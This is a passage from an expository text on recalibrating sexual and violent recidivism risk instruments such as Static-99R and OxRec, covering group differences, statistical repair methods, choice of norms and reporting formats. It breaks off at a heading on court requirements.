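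Lee, Hanson and Blais responded to the ruling in *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* with data on 653 Indigenous and 1,560 White men from five Canadian samples. Authorities had already classified all of them as high in risk or need. Over five years, 16.2% of the Indigenous men and 11.9% of the White men reoffended sexually. Static-99R's AUC was 0.61 for the Indigenous men and 0.70 for the White men. Over ten years the AUCs were closer, at 0.66 and 0.72.

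The five-year rates below come from the logistic curves that Lee and colleagues fitted to each group. The last two columns give the published norms.

| Score | Indigenous men | White men | High-risk norms | Routine norms, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 14.2% | 10.1% | 17.3% | 9.2% |
| 6 | 19.5% | 17.2% | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| 8 | 26.2% | 27.7% | 36.4% | 31.1% |

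At a score of 2, the Indigenous men reoffended almost twice as often as the White men, but the two groups' curves meet between scores of 7 and 8. The high-risk norms are about right for Indigenous men with low scores and about a third too high for those who score 6. For White men they are too high at every score, and the routine norms fit better, although every man in the study came from a high-risk group. The routine norms would underpredict reoffending by more than half for Indigenous men with a score of 2.

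The difference in base rate at a score of 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in slope (0.190 for Indigenous men and 0.306 for White men) was not statistically significant, so it is less certain that the curves meet. The Indigenous rate at a score of 2 also has a wide interval, from about 7% to 15%. About two-thirds of the Indigenous men came from a single sample of men in treatment programmes, and most were from the Prairie provinces, so the rates may not hold in the rest of Canada.

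Lee and colleagues looked for the cause in the individual items. Age at release predicted reoffending among White men (an AUC of 0.62) but not among Indigenous men (0.51). Static-99R gives a man of 30 two points more than a man of 45, but in this sample those points were almost uninformative about an Indigenous man's risk. Having unrelated or stranger victims didn't predict reoffending among the Indigenous men either. Convictions for non-contact offences, which add a point, were associated with slightly less reoffending.

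Three of the 19 items compared differed significantly between the groups, when chance alone would produce about one. The analysis of Static-99R's items included only 59 Indigenous recidivists, so the result for age is a good reason to retest that item but not yet to remove it.

Criminal history items caused a different problem, because an item separates people less well when most of them score a point on it. About 75% of the Indigenous men had four or more earlier sentencing dates, compared with 49% of the White men, and 72% had an earlier conviction for non-sexual violence, compared with 45%. Some of these convictions may also reflect policing. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that Indigenous people in Canada are more likely to be arrested and to receive longer sentences, and they trace higher crime rates to poverty and the effects of colonisation.

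Heavier policing could also raise the recorded reoffending rate. If Indigenous and White men with a score of 2 actually reoffended equally often, the authorities would have to be about 1.9 times as likely to catch and convict the Indigenous men to produce the gap in the table, by Lave and colleagues' formula. A difference that large would need strong evidence for sexual offences, which usually reach the police through victims, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap. The ten-year rates at a score of 2 are closer, at 12.0% for Indigenous men and 9.7% for White men. That would fit earlier detection of Indigenous men, but only three of the five samples had ten years of data.

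### Whether other scales have the same problems

Static-2002R, a related scale with 14 items, did worse in the same Canadian data. Its five-year AUC was 0.69 for White men and 0.56 for Indigenous men, and the Indigenous result was not distinguishable from chance. Indigenous men with the middle score of 3 had a five-year reoffending rate of 16.4%, compared with 6.0% for White men and 13.2% in the high-risk norms. The norms were somewhat low for Indigenous men in the middle of the scale and too high for those at the top. The Indigenous figures come from 173 men, 35 of whom reoffended.

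An evaluator can't assume that every scale fails for the same group or for the same reason, even when the scales measure similar things. An earlier study cited by Lee and colleagues found that STABLE-2007, the scale of changeable risk factors that British Columbia also uses, did not predict sexual reoffending among Indigenous men. This was mostly because of its items on general criminality, while its items on sexual deviance worked equally well for Indigenous and non-Indigenous men. In the newer data on the Static scales, general criminality predicted about equally well for both groups, and the weakest items concerned age and victims. The Violence Risk Scale's version for sexual offending, which also measures change during treatment, predicted reoffending for both groups.

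A transported instrument can also predict too little reoffending. *Development of a risk assessment tool for Japanese sex offenders* describes a version of Static-99 for men with paraphilias, or atypical sexual interests. It ranked the men well, with an AUC of 0.76, and nobody in the low-risk group reoffended during the study. But about a third of the high-risk group reoffended within a year. In Hanson and Thornton's original table, 39% of men who scored 6 or more reoffended within five years, an average risk of roughly 9% per year.

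The Japanese researchers warn against a direct comparison because the kinds of offending differed so much. Men with paraphilias are also a selected group, and many ordinary prisoners convicted of sexual offences have none. A clinic that used the original rates to plan its first year of supervision could still have greatly underestimated the number of new offences, even though the scores ranked the men correctly by risk.

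## Repairing the probabilities

If a table is wrong because local men really reoffend at a different rate, the evaluator can change the probabilities and keep the instrument. The change should be no larger than needed to correct the table, because every number estimated from local data adds chance error.

### Four sizes of repair

| Repair | Formula | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | logit(new p) = a + logit(old p) | 1 |
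| Shift intercept and slope | logit(new p) = a + b × logit(old p) | 2 |
| Re-estimate the item weights | logit(new p) = B0 + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ | 11 for Static-99R |
| Build a new instrument | The same form, with newly chosen items | One per candidate item, plus B0 |

In the third formula, x₁ to x₁₀ are a man's points on the ten items and w₁ to w₁₀ are their new weights.

To shift the intercept, the evaluator finds the value of a that makes the expected number of recidivists equal the observed number. In the earlier example of 1,000 men, the table predicted 85.8 recidivists and 60 reoffended. Setting a to −0.40 (interval −0.66 to −0.13) lowers the expected total to 60. The predicted rates for scores of 2, 4 and 6 fall from 4.6%, 9.2% and 17.6% to 3.1%, 6.4% and 12.6%, close to the 2.8%, 6.7% and 13.0% observed. Multiplying every rate by 60/85.8 gives almost the same answer here. But where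 local men reoffend more than the table predicts, multiplication can push a high scorer's probability above 100%, which a shift in log odds never does.

An intercept shift is not enough when the errors differ by score. In British Columbia, Static-99R's predicted rates were right on average but too low for the lowest scorers and too high for the highest. The intercept shift *a* would therefore be near zero, and the errors would remain.

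Estimating the slope takes many more recidivists. With the 60 in the example, the margin of error around b is about ±0.44, which is too wide to distinguish a slope of 0.8 from 1. The margin would fall to about ±0.34 with 100 recidivists and ±0.17 with 400. A service with fewer than 100 recidivists should usually leave the slope at 1 unless larger studies of similar men suggest otherwise.

*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth*, a study of fertility treatment, shows how re-estimating the weights differs from changing the slope. Recalibrating the intercept and slope multiplied every weight by about 0.75. The weight for one type of treatment changed from 0.216 to 0.161, and the weight for male infertility from −0.101 to −0.075. When the researchers re-estimated each weight separately, the treatment weight fell to almost zero (−0.006) and the male infertility weight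 changed sign (0.051). Only re-estimating the weights can correct an item that has stopped working, such as Static-99R's age item among Indigenous men in Canada, if that result holds up.

A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten recidivists for each weight being re-estimated. For Static-99R's ten items, that means 100 recidivists, or about 1,500 ordinary releases followed for five years. With fewer, the new weights may fit chance patterns in the local data and predict worse than the old ones.

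A new instrument makes sense when the old one leaves out important predictors or uses items that local files don't contain. In *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026) tested FoVOx, a Swedish tool that predicts violent reoffending by forensic psychiatric patients, on 767 patients discharged between 2014 and 2023. Its two-year predictions needed little recalibration, with a calibration intercept of 0.20 and a slope of 0.95. The team still developed FoVOx2, using data from 906 patients, of whom 172 reoffended violently, and added predictors such as personality disorder and treatment with the antipsychotic clozapine.

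FoVOx2 had a two-year AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the old tool, but the researchers tested FoVOx2 on the patients they had used to build it. After they corrected for this, its Harrell's C was 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the old tool. FoVOx2 may be worth adopting because it ranks patients by risk better, but its near-perfect calibration is not a reason to adopt it, since a model almost always fits the average of its own development data.

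### Two repairs worked from the published norms

The change from the 2016 to the 2021 routine norms is close to a pure intercept shift. The five-year rate for a score of 2 fell from 5.6% to 4.6%:

logit(4.6%) − logit(5.6%) = −3.03 − (−2.82) = −0.21

Applying the same shift to the old rate of 20.5% for a score of 6 gives a logit of −1.56, or 17.3%. The published rate is 17.6% (interval 15.8% to 19.6%), so someone with the old table and only the new rate for a score of 2 could have estimated the other new rates well enough. This fits Lee and Hanson's hypothesis in *Updated 5-Year and New 10-Year Sexual Recidivism Rate Norms for Static-99R* (2021) that B0 varies between samples while B1 stays stable. However, the two editions share most of their samples, so this is not an independent test.

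The same method fails badly between the routine and high-risk/high-need tables. At a score of 2, the rate rises from 4.6% to 11.3%, a shift of +0.97 in log-odds. The next table shows the results of applying that shift to the other scores, then of applying an intercept and a slope.

| Score | Routine, 2021 | Intercept shift only | Intercept and slope | High-risk, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
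| 2 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 21.1% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| 6 | 17.6% | 36.1% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 31.0% | 54.3% | 36.3% | 36.3% |

The intercept shift alone gives a man who scores 8 a more than 50% chance of reoffending within five years, but the published high-risk rate for that score is 36.3%. Adding a slope, with a at about −0.03 and b at about 0.67, fits the high-risk table almost exactly. This is because both published tables are logistic curves, and an intercept and a slope can always convert one such curve into another. Real local data would not fit so closely. The high-risk curve is also much less certain than the routine one. Helmus and colleagues list 164 recidivists among the 860 men used to fit it, compared with 483 recidivists for the routine curve.

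### Letting the data choose the repair

Researchers who update clinical models often use a closed testing procedure to decide how much to change. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends it to outcomes with more than two categories. For an ordinary yes-or-no outcome, the procedure uses likelihood ratio tests, which compare how well two models explain the same data, in this order:

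1. Compare the original model with a full refit of the item weights. If the refit is not significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the intercept shift with the refit. If the refit is not significantly better, shift only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare the intercept-and-slope repair with the refit. If the refit is still significantly better, adopt it, and if not, change only the intercept and slope.

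If the original model is correct, the first test wrongly rejects it only about 5% of the time, and the later tests run only after a rejection. This protects a service from rebuilding an instrument because of noise.

The protection also makes the procedure more likely to miss a simple error. For Static-99R, the first test allows 11 numbers to change at once. In the example of 1,000 men, a test of the intercept alone gives strong evidence of overprediction (P ≈ 0.002). If the true shift were that size, the first step of closed testing would detect it only about half the time. The other half of the time, the service would keep a table that predicts 43% too many recidivists. For a small service that mainly suspects a change in the base rate, testing the intercept directly is the better choice.

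Recalibration can also make good predictions worse. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients whose true risks were known, so he could measure each prediction's error. For models developed on 500 patients, every recalibration method he tested made predictions worse when it used only 100 local patients. In one case where 10% of patients had the outcome, the average error of a neural-network model rose from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. A sample of 100 such patients includes only about ten with the outcome, too few to estimate an intercept and slope.

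In the simulation, recalibrating with 500 local patients helped a lot only where the model had been poor. In real clinical data, where the outcome was more common in one population than in another, 500 local patients were enough to correct most of the error. These results support checking a model before recalibrating it, but the sample size can't be applied directly to sexual recidivism, because at a five-year rate of 6.7%, 500 men would include only about 33 recidivists.

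### Putting a base rate into the combined equation

Services that use both Static-99R and STABLE-2007, the scale of changeable risk factors, usually give everyone in the same combined level the same rate. Hanson and Thornton, in *Obtaining More Precise Risk Estimates from Static-99R / STABLE-2007 Combinations*, propose an equation instead:

logit(p) = B0 + 0.215 × Static-99R + 0.0677 × STABLE-2007

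The two weights come from a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 6,825 men. The base rate comes from the Dynamic Supervision Project, a Canadian study whose researchers searched unusually hard for new offences. Men at the study's average level of risk had a five-year recidivism rate of 7.5%, and a typical man at that level scored 2 on Static-99R and 7 on STABLE-2007. Combining sources this way is legitimate as long as they all use the same scoring.

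The logit of 7.5% is −2.512. That is the value of the whole right-hand side for a man with scores of 2 and 7, so B0 for uncentred scores is lower:

B0 = −2.512 − 0.215 × 2 − 0.0677 × 7 = −3.416

For a man who scores 6 and 14, the equation gives log-odds of −3.416 + 1.290 + 0.948 = −1.178, or a probability of 23.5%. Hanson and Thornton get the same answer by subtracting 2 and 7 from his scores and using −2.512 as B0. Someone who used that B0 but forgot to subtract would get 43.2%.

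A wrong base rate is harder to notice than a wrong formula, and it affects every man's estimate. The table shows what the same man's estimate would be with other rates for the reference scores of 2 and 7.

| Five-year rate at scores of 2 and 7 | B0 | Estimate for scores of 6 and 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | −4.08 | 13.7% |
| 6% | −3.66 | 19.5% |
| 7.5% | −3.42 | 23.5% |
| 10% | −3.10 | 29.7% |

Hanson and Thornton give a margin of error of 20.2% to 27.3% for the 23.5% estimate, but it covers only uncertainty in the weight for STABLE-2007. They could not include uncertainty in the base rate, and argue that this matters little because the Dynamic Supervision Project collected its data so carefully. But careful data collection makes the base rate accurate only for that group of Canadians. Men at the average level in British Columbia had a rate of 6.0%, which would lower the estimate to 19.5%, outside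 the published margin.

The base rate must also describe men with the reference scores, not the whole group. In the routine samples behind Static-99R, 6.7% of all men reoffended within five years, but only 4.6% of those who scored 2 did. If an evaluator used the overall rate for a score of 2, estimates for low scorers would be almost 50% too high. Few local men will have the reference scores, so it is better to choose the B0 that makes the equation's expected number of reoffenders match the observed number.

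The equation can also test one explanation for why base rates differ. Helmus (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted*, reports that earlier researchers thought changeable risk factors were the most likely reason that men with the same Static-99R score reoffend at different rates in different samples. If so, scoring those factors would be better than shifting the table. But the gap of 0.97 between the routine and high-risk tables at a score of 2 equals about 14 points on STABLE-2007, which has a standard deviation of 4.7. The men in the high-risk samples probably had more of these risk factors, but almost certainly not that many more, so a local base rate would still be necessary.

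Adjusting each man's estimate by judgement is a poor substitute for either. Helmus cites a meta-analysis in which all three studies of such overrides found that they made predictions less accurate.

### When there are few recidivists

A small service can choose between a local table, which fits its own population but contains a lot of chance error, and pooled norms, which are precise but may describe different men. Shrinkage is a compromise that moves the old table only part of the way towards the local result:

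a used = w × a estimated locally

w = V / (V + 1/O)

O is the number of local recidivists, and 1/O is roughly the variance of the local estimate. V is the variance of the true base rate across places, in log odds. Helmus and colleagues put the average five-year rate in routine samples between 5% and 15%. If that range covers nearly all such places, the standard deviation is about 0.3 and V is about 0.09. This value of V is only a rough assumption, partly because some of the range reflects differences in the men's scores.

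| Local recidivists | Weight on the local result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 31% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 100 | 90% |

With five recidivists, the service would mostly keep the pooled norms, and with 100 it would mostly rely on its own data. It can shrink the slope towards 1 in the same way.

Shrinkage reduces the harm from a small sample but isn't a substitute for more data. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) tested a related method, which scales down all the weights in a newly built model. The method often made acceptable calibration more likely, but much of the benefit disappeared in small samples because the amount of shrinkage was hard to estimate. The paper advises against using it to justify a smaller study.

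Even pooled data can be sparse, as they are for the Child Pornography Offender Risk Tool (CPORT). The tool covers men convicted of child pornography offences, including those whose only offence is possession, whom Static-99R excludes. *Sexual Recidivism Norms by CPORT Score* (2026) combines individual records from six routine samples in Canada, Europe and the United Kingdom, but these include only 956 men. Baskurt et al. (2025) pooled 21 samples of men with such offences and found that 5.9% had a new recorded sexual offence of any kind. At that rate, about 56 of the 956 men would be recidivists, which is enough to fit a smooth curve across the scores but hardly enough to estimate a separate rate for each one.

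A single country may have far fewer recidivists. *Spanish Validation of the Child Pornography Offender Risk Tool* (Soldino, Carbonell-Vayá and Seigfried-Spellar, 2021) followed 304 men arrested in Spain, seven of whom (2.3%) reoffended sexually within five years. The interval around that rate runs from about 1.1% to 4.7%, so Spain's rate is probably below the pooled 5.9%, but it could be below by a little or a lot. With seven recidivists and the same V, the local result gets a weight of 39%, and the shrunken estimate is 4.1%. I would not treat that estimate as precise, because the pooled studies followed men for different periods, but it is a safer starting point than either 2.3% or 5.9%.

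### Moving OxRec to new countries

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, has gone through these repairs in three countries. It uses 14 items to predict violent reoffending after prison, and its developers built it on Swedish data. As *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* points out, they published the formula and every coefficient, so researchers elsewhere can adjust any part of it. The formula is:

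p = 1 − S^exp(L)

L is the weighted sum of a person's items, and S is the share of people with an L of zero who would not reoffend in the period. Changing S works like shifting the intercept, and multiplying L by a constant works like changing the slope.

*Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) tested the tool on 9,072 people released from Dutch prisons. Within two years, 16% had a new conviction for violence, compared with 21% in Sweden, and the original formula predicted too many new convictions. The researchers first changed S, but that was not enough, so they added a multiplier for L. They had planned to re-estimate the weights of individual items only if both steps failed, and this wasn't needed.

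*Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) made the same two changes with data on 1,770 people. The table applies the three published two-year formulas to the same values of L.

| L | Sweden (S = 0.6775) | Netherlands (S = 0.7810, L × 0.7644) | England (S = 0.3509, L × 0.5372) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| −1 | 13% | 11% | 46% |
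| 0 | 32% | 22% | 65% |
| 1 | 65% | 41% | 83% |

The Dutch repair hardly changes the estimate for low-risk people but cuts it by more than a third for those at highest risk. The English estimates are far higher, largely because the English study counted people the police suspected of a violent offence as well as those convicted of one. The English formula therefore predicts a different outcome, and a parole board would be badly mistaken to read the 46% as the chance of a conviction.

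Both studies also lacked some of the original items. For each missing item, the researchers gave everyone the Swedish average, which adds the same constant to every L. Re-estimating S absorbs that constant, so the average prediction stays right, but the tool loses whatever the item contributed to ranking people by risk.

In Tajikistan, the two-step repair was not quite enough. In *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2022) followed 970 people, of whom 144 went back to prison for violence within a year. About 85% had served at least two years, compared with 4% in Sweden, and time served had a different relationship with reoffending. The researchers suggest that a mass amnesty in 2019 was the reason. They re-estimated the weights for time served, but the AUC rose only from 0.69 to 0.70. If the amnesty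 caused the difference, the new weights may not suit people released in years without one.

Fazel and colleagues report that expected and observed totals agreed after the Dutch repair. That agreement is weak evidence, because they chose the new numbers to fit the same people. A repaired table needs to be tested on people released later or elsewhere.

Repairs also affect decisions that depend on a fixed threshold. Very few people on probation in the Netherlands had a repaired two-year risk of violence above 30%, which made that threshold useless for them. If a service reserves its intensive programme for people above 30%, a repair could leave the programme almost empty without changing anyone's rank.

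### Outcomes that the score has changed

Recalibration assumes that the score predicts reoffending without affecting it. But if high scorers get more treatment and supervision, and these work, they reoffend less because of their scores.

Suppose 20% of men with a high score would reoffend without special supervision, and supervision prevents two-fifths of that reoffending. The service supervises all of them and observes a rate of 12%, so a table fitted to its data will give 12% for this score. If managers then decide that 12% is too low to justify the cost and end the supervision, the rate will return to 20%.

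The 12% is a correct forecast for men who will get the same supervision, but it is wrong as an estimate of what they would do without it. Managers need an estimate without supervision to decide who should be supervised.

Effective supervision of high scorers also flattens the slope, which can make the instrument appear to predict poorly. In British Columbia, the norms may have been too high for men at the highest combined level, or supervision may have prevented some of their offences. Reoffending rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Supervision can also increase recorded reoffending, because officers who watch a man closely are more likely to catch him.

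If a service knows how many high scorers received a programme and how well it works, it can make a rough correction:

untreated rate = observed rate / (1 − share treated × reduction in reoffending)

If the observed rate is 12%, 80% of the men were treated and treatment reduces their rate by 30%, the untreated rate is about 15.8%. The figure for the reduction should come from a trial or a strong comparison study, and the service should report a range because estimates of treatment effects for sexual offending vary widely.

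Another option is to include treatment as a predictor in the model and calculate each man's risk with treatment set to "none". FoVOx2 includes clozapine, and patients taking it at discharge had about 0.3 times the rate of violent reoffending of otherwise similar patients. But doctors don't prescribe clozapine at random, and patients who accept the drug and its regular blood tests may differ in other ways that lower their risk. Setting clozapine to "none" therefore might not show what would happen if a patient stopped taking it.

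Sivak and colleagues avoided part of the problem by starting follow-up only after compulsory care had ended, so legal restrictions could not lower the recidivism rate. But the courts had chosen whom to discharge partly based on risk, and the results describe only the discharged patients.

A service can also compare men just above and just below the score at which supervision increases. If supervision has no effect, reoffending should keep rising across that point, from 12.8% at a score of 5 to 17.6% at a score of 6 in the routine norms. A drop would suggest that supervision works. The comparison requires a large system, because among 1,000 typical men only about 74 score 5 and 36 score 6, and about nine and six of them, respectively, would be expected to reoffend. Where supervision places are scarce, assigning them by lottery among men with similar scores would give a clearer answer. Data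 from before the service began using the score can also help, but using them brings back the problem of falling base rates.

### How often to check again

In medicine, where outcomes may be known within weeks, researchers can update a model several times a year. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* compared updates every one, two, four and eight quarters, which allowed between 3 and 24 updates over the study. Closed testing led to fewer updates than automatic recalibration or refitting at every interval, so many of the scheduled updates had too little evidence to justify them.

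Checks against five-year recidivism have to be less frequent. A service that releases 300 men a year can expect about 20 five-year recidivists from each year's group, so it needs three years of releases to reach 60. A formal check every three years would suit it. A service that releases 50 men a year would need 18 years to reach the same number and should pool its data with other services.

Checking the table every year and repairing it after each significant result would sometimes change the rates because of chance alone. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a perfectly accurate table has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Men with the same score would then get different probabilities depending on the year they were assessed.

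Two-year outcomes can give an earlier warning. If the yearly risk falls by about 12% for each year without a new offence, about half of the men who reoffend within five years do so in the first two. The projection method in the 2021 workbook can convert a five-year rate into an expected two-year rate, which is about 2.2% for a score of 2. A large gap between the observed and expected two-year rates is a reason to bring the formal check forward, but not to change the five-year table yet, because men may be reoffending earlier or later than before.

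Events such as a change in the law, a new police database, or a new rule about who gets scored or supervised call for a new check even if none is due. The evaluator should then use only releases from after the change, even if that means relying mainly on the pooled norms for several years.

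## Choosing a comparison group and reporting the result

An evaluator without usable local data has to take the probability from a published table, and Static-99R has two. A score of 2 corresponds to a five-year recidivism rate of 4.6% in the routine norms and 11.3% in the high-risk/high-need norms, which describe men whom authorities had already identified as dangerous. Because the rate depends on which table the evaluator chooses, an evaluator who reports only one figure is also giving the court an opinion about which group the man resembles.

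### Where the choice matters most

These five-year rates and 95% intervals come from the 2021 workbook by Helmus and colleagues.

| Score | Routine | High-risk/high-need | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% (4.0–5.2) | 11.3% (8.6–14.6) | 2.5 |
| 4 | 9.2% (8.4–10.1) | 17.3% (14.5–20.5) | 1.9 |
| 6 | 17.6% (15.8–19.6) | 25.7% (21.5–30.3) | 1.5 |
| 8 | 31.0% (27.0–35.4) | 36.3% (28.8–44.5) | 1.2 |
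| 10 | 48.7% (42.0–55.4) | 48.4% (36.6–60.5) | 1.0 |

The gap between the routine and high-risk tables narrows as scores rise because the high-risk curve is flatter. At a score of 2, the log odds are 0.97 higher in the high-risk table. This difference shrinks by about 0.12 with each additional point and is almost zero at 10.

This is probably because, as with the committed Californians, officials seldom single out a low scorer unless they know something worrying that Static-99R doesn't measure. Extra information about a high scorer also tends to repeat what his record shows. Helmus notes that risk factors usually occur together, so each new one adds less to a scale that already counts several. The exact score at which the curves meet is uncertain because hardly anyone scores 10.

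The choice of table can change the outcome of a case when the law sets a threshold. In Washington state, according to Helmus, "likely" to reoffend means a probability above 50%. Neither table reaches 50% within five years at any score. Over twenty years, the projected rate is below 50% in both tables for a score of 6 and above 50% in both for a score of 8. For a score of 7, it is 40.2% in the routine table and 51.1% in the high-risk table.

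### Deciding which group a man resembles

The developers consider the routine table right for most situations. Their workbook allows the high-risk table if a man has unusually many risk factors that Static-99R doesn't score, and its sample reports use a second instrument to measure them. In one report, a man scores 6 on STABLE-2007, close to the routine average of 7, so the evaluator keeps the routine table. In another, a man scores 30 on the Violence Risk Scale's version for sexual offending, above the average of 27.2 in high-risk groups, so the evaluator uses the high-risk table.

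Both examples are clear cases, but the templates give no cut-off for the cases in between, so two careful evaluators could put a man with 12 on STABLE-2007 in different groups. Hanson and Thornton's combined equation removes the need to choose a group. For a man who scores 4 on Static-99R, it gives a five-year rate of 11.1% if his STABLE-2007 score is 7, 14.9% if it is 12 and 16.7% if it is 14. The estimate rises gradually, whereas switching tables would move it from 9.2% to 17.3% in one step. The equation still needs a sound base rate, and the combined norms overpredicted badly in British Columbia, so it works best where a local check has set B0.

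Other researchers want a different table for commitment cases. *The 2015 static-99r* presents its rates, calculated with the Bridgewater men included, as a viable option for men facing commitment and other high-risk offenders. A special table is reasonable because men at commitment trials have usually passed through several rounds of screening, and few men in a routine sample have. But the released Californian patients had been through that screening too and still reoffended less than either table predicted, though they may have been the safest of those committed. Follow-up data on men whom the same state evaluated and then released would be much better evidence for a special table than the screening itself.

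Choosing the high-risk table on a general impression of dangerousness is close to overriding the score, and overrides have a poor record. Helmus describes a study of 441 people released from Minnesota prisons in 2012, in which an actuarial scale was strongly related to new sexual arrests. A committee that included a prison warden, a police representative and a treatment specialist saw the scale's results along with other information, but the risk levels the committee assigned had little or no relation to new arrests. In another study, evaluators agreed about when to override a score hardly more often than they would have by chance.

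Helmus suggests that a final opinion more than ten percentage points from the actuarial estimate needs a pretty strong justification. That limit is useful for high scorers but loose for low scorers. Without such a justification, an evaluator could still raise the estimate for a man with a score of 2 from 4.6% to 14.6%, which is above even the high-risk rate.

### The side that hires the evaluator

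Evaluators' choices of norms and reporting practices tend to vary with the side they work for. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 109 experts who carry out commitment evaluations. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour routine norms, five-year rates and confidence intervals, while those who usually worked for the prosecution were more likely to favour high-risk norms and ten-year rates. Evaluators employed by state agencies were closer in practice to those who worked for the prosecution, but were the most likely to say that choosing a comparison group was difficult.

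In the current tables, the defence's preferred comparison group and follow-up period give a man with a score of 4 a recidivism rate of 9.2%, and the prosecution's give him 27.3%. Both figures are correct readings of the workbook. A court that hears them without labels could easily think the experts disagree about the man, when they have only used different groups and periods.

The survey can't show that being hired by one side changes an expert's opinion, because lawyers may hire experts whose views already suit them, as Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* points out. Either process would give the court slanted figures. There is also evidence that individual evaluators differ. *Do risk measure scores and diagnoses predict evaluator opinions* (2024) describes commitment evaluators as "not interchangeable", with patterns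 of opinion that probably reflect something about themselves as well as the men they assess.

Helmus cites research in which Static-99R scores were much less prone to this bias than scores on a psychopathy checklist with more subjective items. Strict scoring rules seem to help, and strict reporting rules could too. The workbook advises evaluators to choose one template for each setting and not to change it to support a position. A state agency could go further and set the table, follow-up period and format for all its evaluators before they see a case.

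### Percentile, risk ratio or absolute rate

The evaluator must also choose how to express the result. Each of the three usual formats depends on a different assumption about what stays the same in a new place.

| Format | Result for a score of 4 | What must hold locally |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank | 80th | Local men's scores are distributed like those of the reference group |
| Risk ratio | 1.94 times the rate at a score of 2 | Each point raises risk by the usual factor (B1) |
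| Absolute rate | 9.2% in five years | Both the base rate (B0) and B1 |

A percentile needs no follow-up data, so a fall in reoffending can't make it wrong, but it does depend on who is in the reference group. The workbook's percentiles come from 2,011 Canadian men released between 1990 and 2005, and Helmus and colleagues report that they also fit men in Sweden and California acceptably. They would not fit the workbook's American correctional sample of 186 men, whose average score is 3.3, compared with 2.3 in the Canadian group. If scores in the American sample follow a roughly normal curve, a score of 4 is near the 60th percentile. Percentiles can also become outdated. If prisons now release older men, whose scores are lower because of the age points, a man with a score of 4 ranks higher among them than he would have in 2000.

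Percentiles also need careful wording. The 80th percentile for a score of 4 is a midpoint, because 74% of the men scored lower, 11% scored the same and 15% scored higher. One of the workbook's templates says that a man with a score of 6 scored higher than 94% of men, but only about 92% scored lower. The same wording for a score of 4 would give 80% instead of 74%.

A risk ratio requires more assumptions. Its value of 1.94 comes from eight routine samples in which each additional point multiplied the rate of reoffending by 1.39. In the high-risk norms, a man who scores 4 has only 1.5 times the five-year rate of a man who scores 2. Among the Indigenous men in Lee and colleagues' Canadian data, the ratio was 1.4.

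*The key role of base rates* (2025), a Swiss review, recommends relying mainly on percentiles. It covers Static-99R and three other instruments for violent, general and intimate partner offences. The researchers analysed 102 studies, 24 of which gave enough information to estimate how often each instrument flags people who reoffend and people who don't. They combined those estimates with base rates from the instruments' original samples and from recent statistics.

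| Offence predicted | Share of flagged people who reoffend |
|---|---|
| Sexual | 3–13% |
| Intimate partner violence | 19–28% |
| Violent | 22–24% |
| General | 34–38% |

The four instruments ranked people about equally well, with median AUCs between 0.68 and 0.71. The large differences in the table therefore come mostly from the base rates. Since these vary between countries and over time, the review concludes that evaluators should interpret expected recidivism rates with caution. The review's estimates are rough, because most studies didn't report enough to be usable and up to half may have been at risk of bias. The range for sexual offences also combines everyone above a cut-off, so it shouldn't replace the rate for a particular score.

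The advice suits a service that only ranks people, but not a court that must apply a probability threshold. A man with a score of 8 is at the 99th percentile, but his five-year rate in the routine table is 31%. A judge who heard only the percentile could mistake it for near-certainty and commit him as "more likely than not" to reoffend within five years. Percentiles are least informative in this range. Between scores of 6 and 8, the percentile rises only from 94 to 99, while the five-year rate rises from 17.6% to 31.0%.

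Helmus finds it ironic that commitment, one of the most severe restrictions on liberty, depends on the recidivism rate, the least reliable figure that risk scales provide. If an evaluator leaves the rate out, the judge still has to decide whether the man's risk exceeds the threshold, and will have to guess. It is better to report the rate along with evidence of how far off it might be.

Policy questions also require absolute rates. Hanson (2023), in *Declaration of R. Karl Hanson*, gave them to a federal court in a challenge to Michigan's sex offender registry. He wrote that of 100 people with a sexual conviction, 80 to 90 would have no new recorded sexual offence after ten years. A percentile can't express that, because half of any group is always above its median. For people of above-average risk, he gave a five-year range of 9% to 40%, which matches the routine table's rates for scores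 of 4 to 9. That range reflects differences between scores, so a court shouldn't read it as the margin of error for one man.

The format also affects how dangerous a man seems. According to the workbook, people tend to see the most risk from risk ratios or labels such as "above average", and the least from recidivism rates. The workbook generally favours giving all the formats together. For a score of 4, a reader then learns that the man's risk is about twice that of a man with the median score, and that about nine in ten men like him have no new recorded sexual offence within five years.

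### What courts have required

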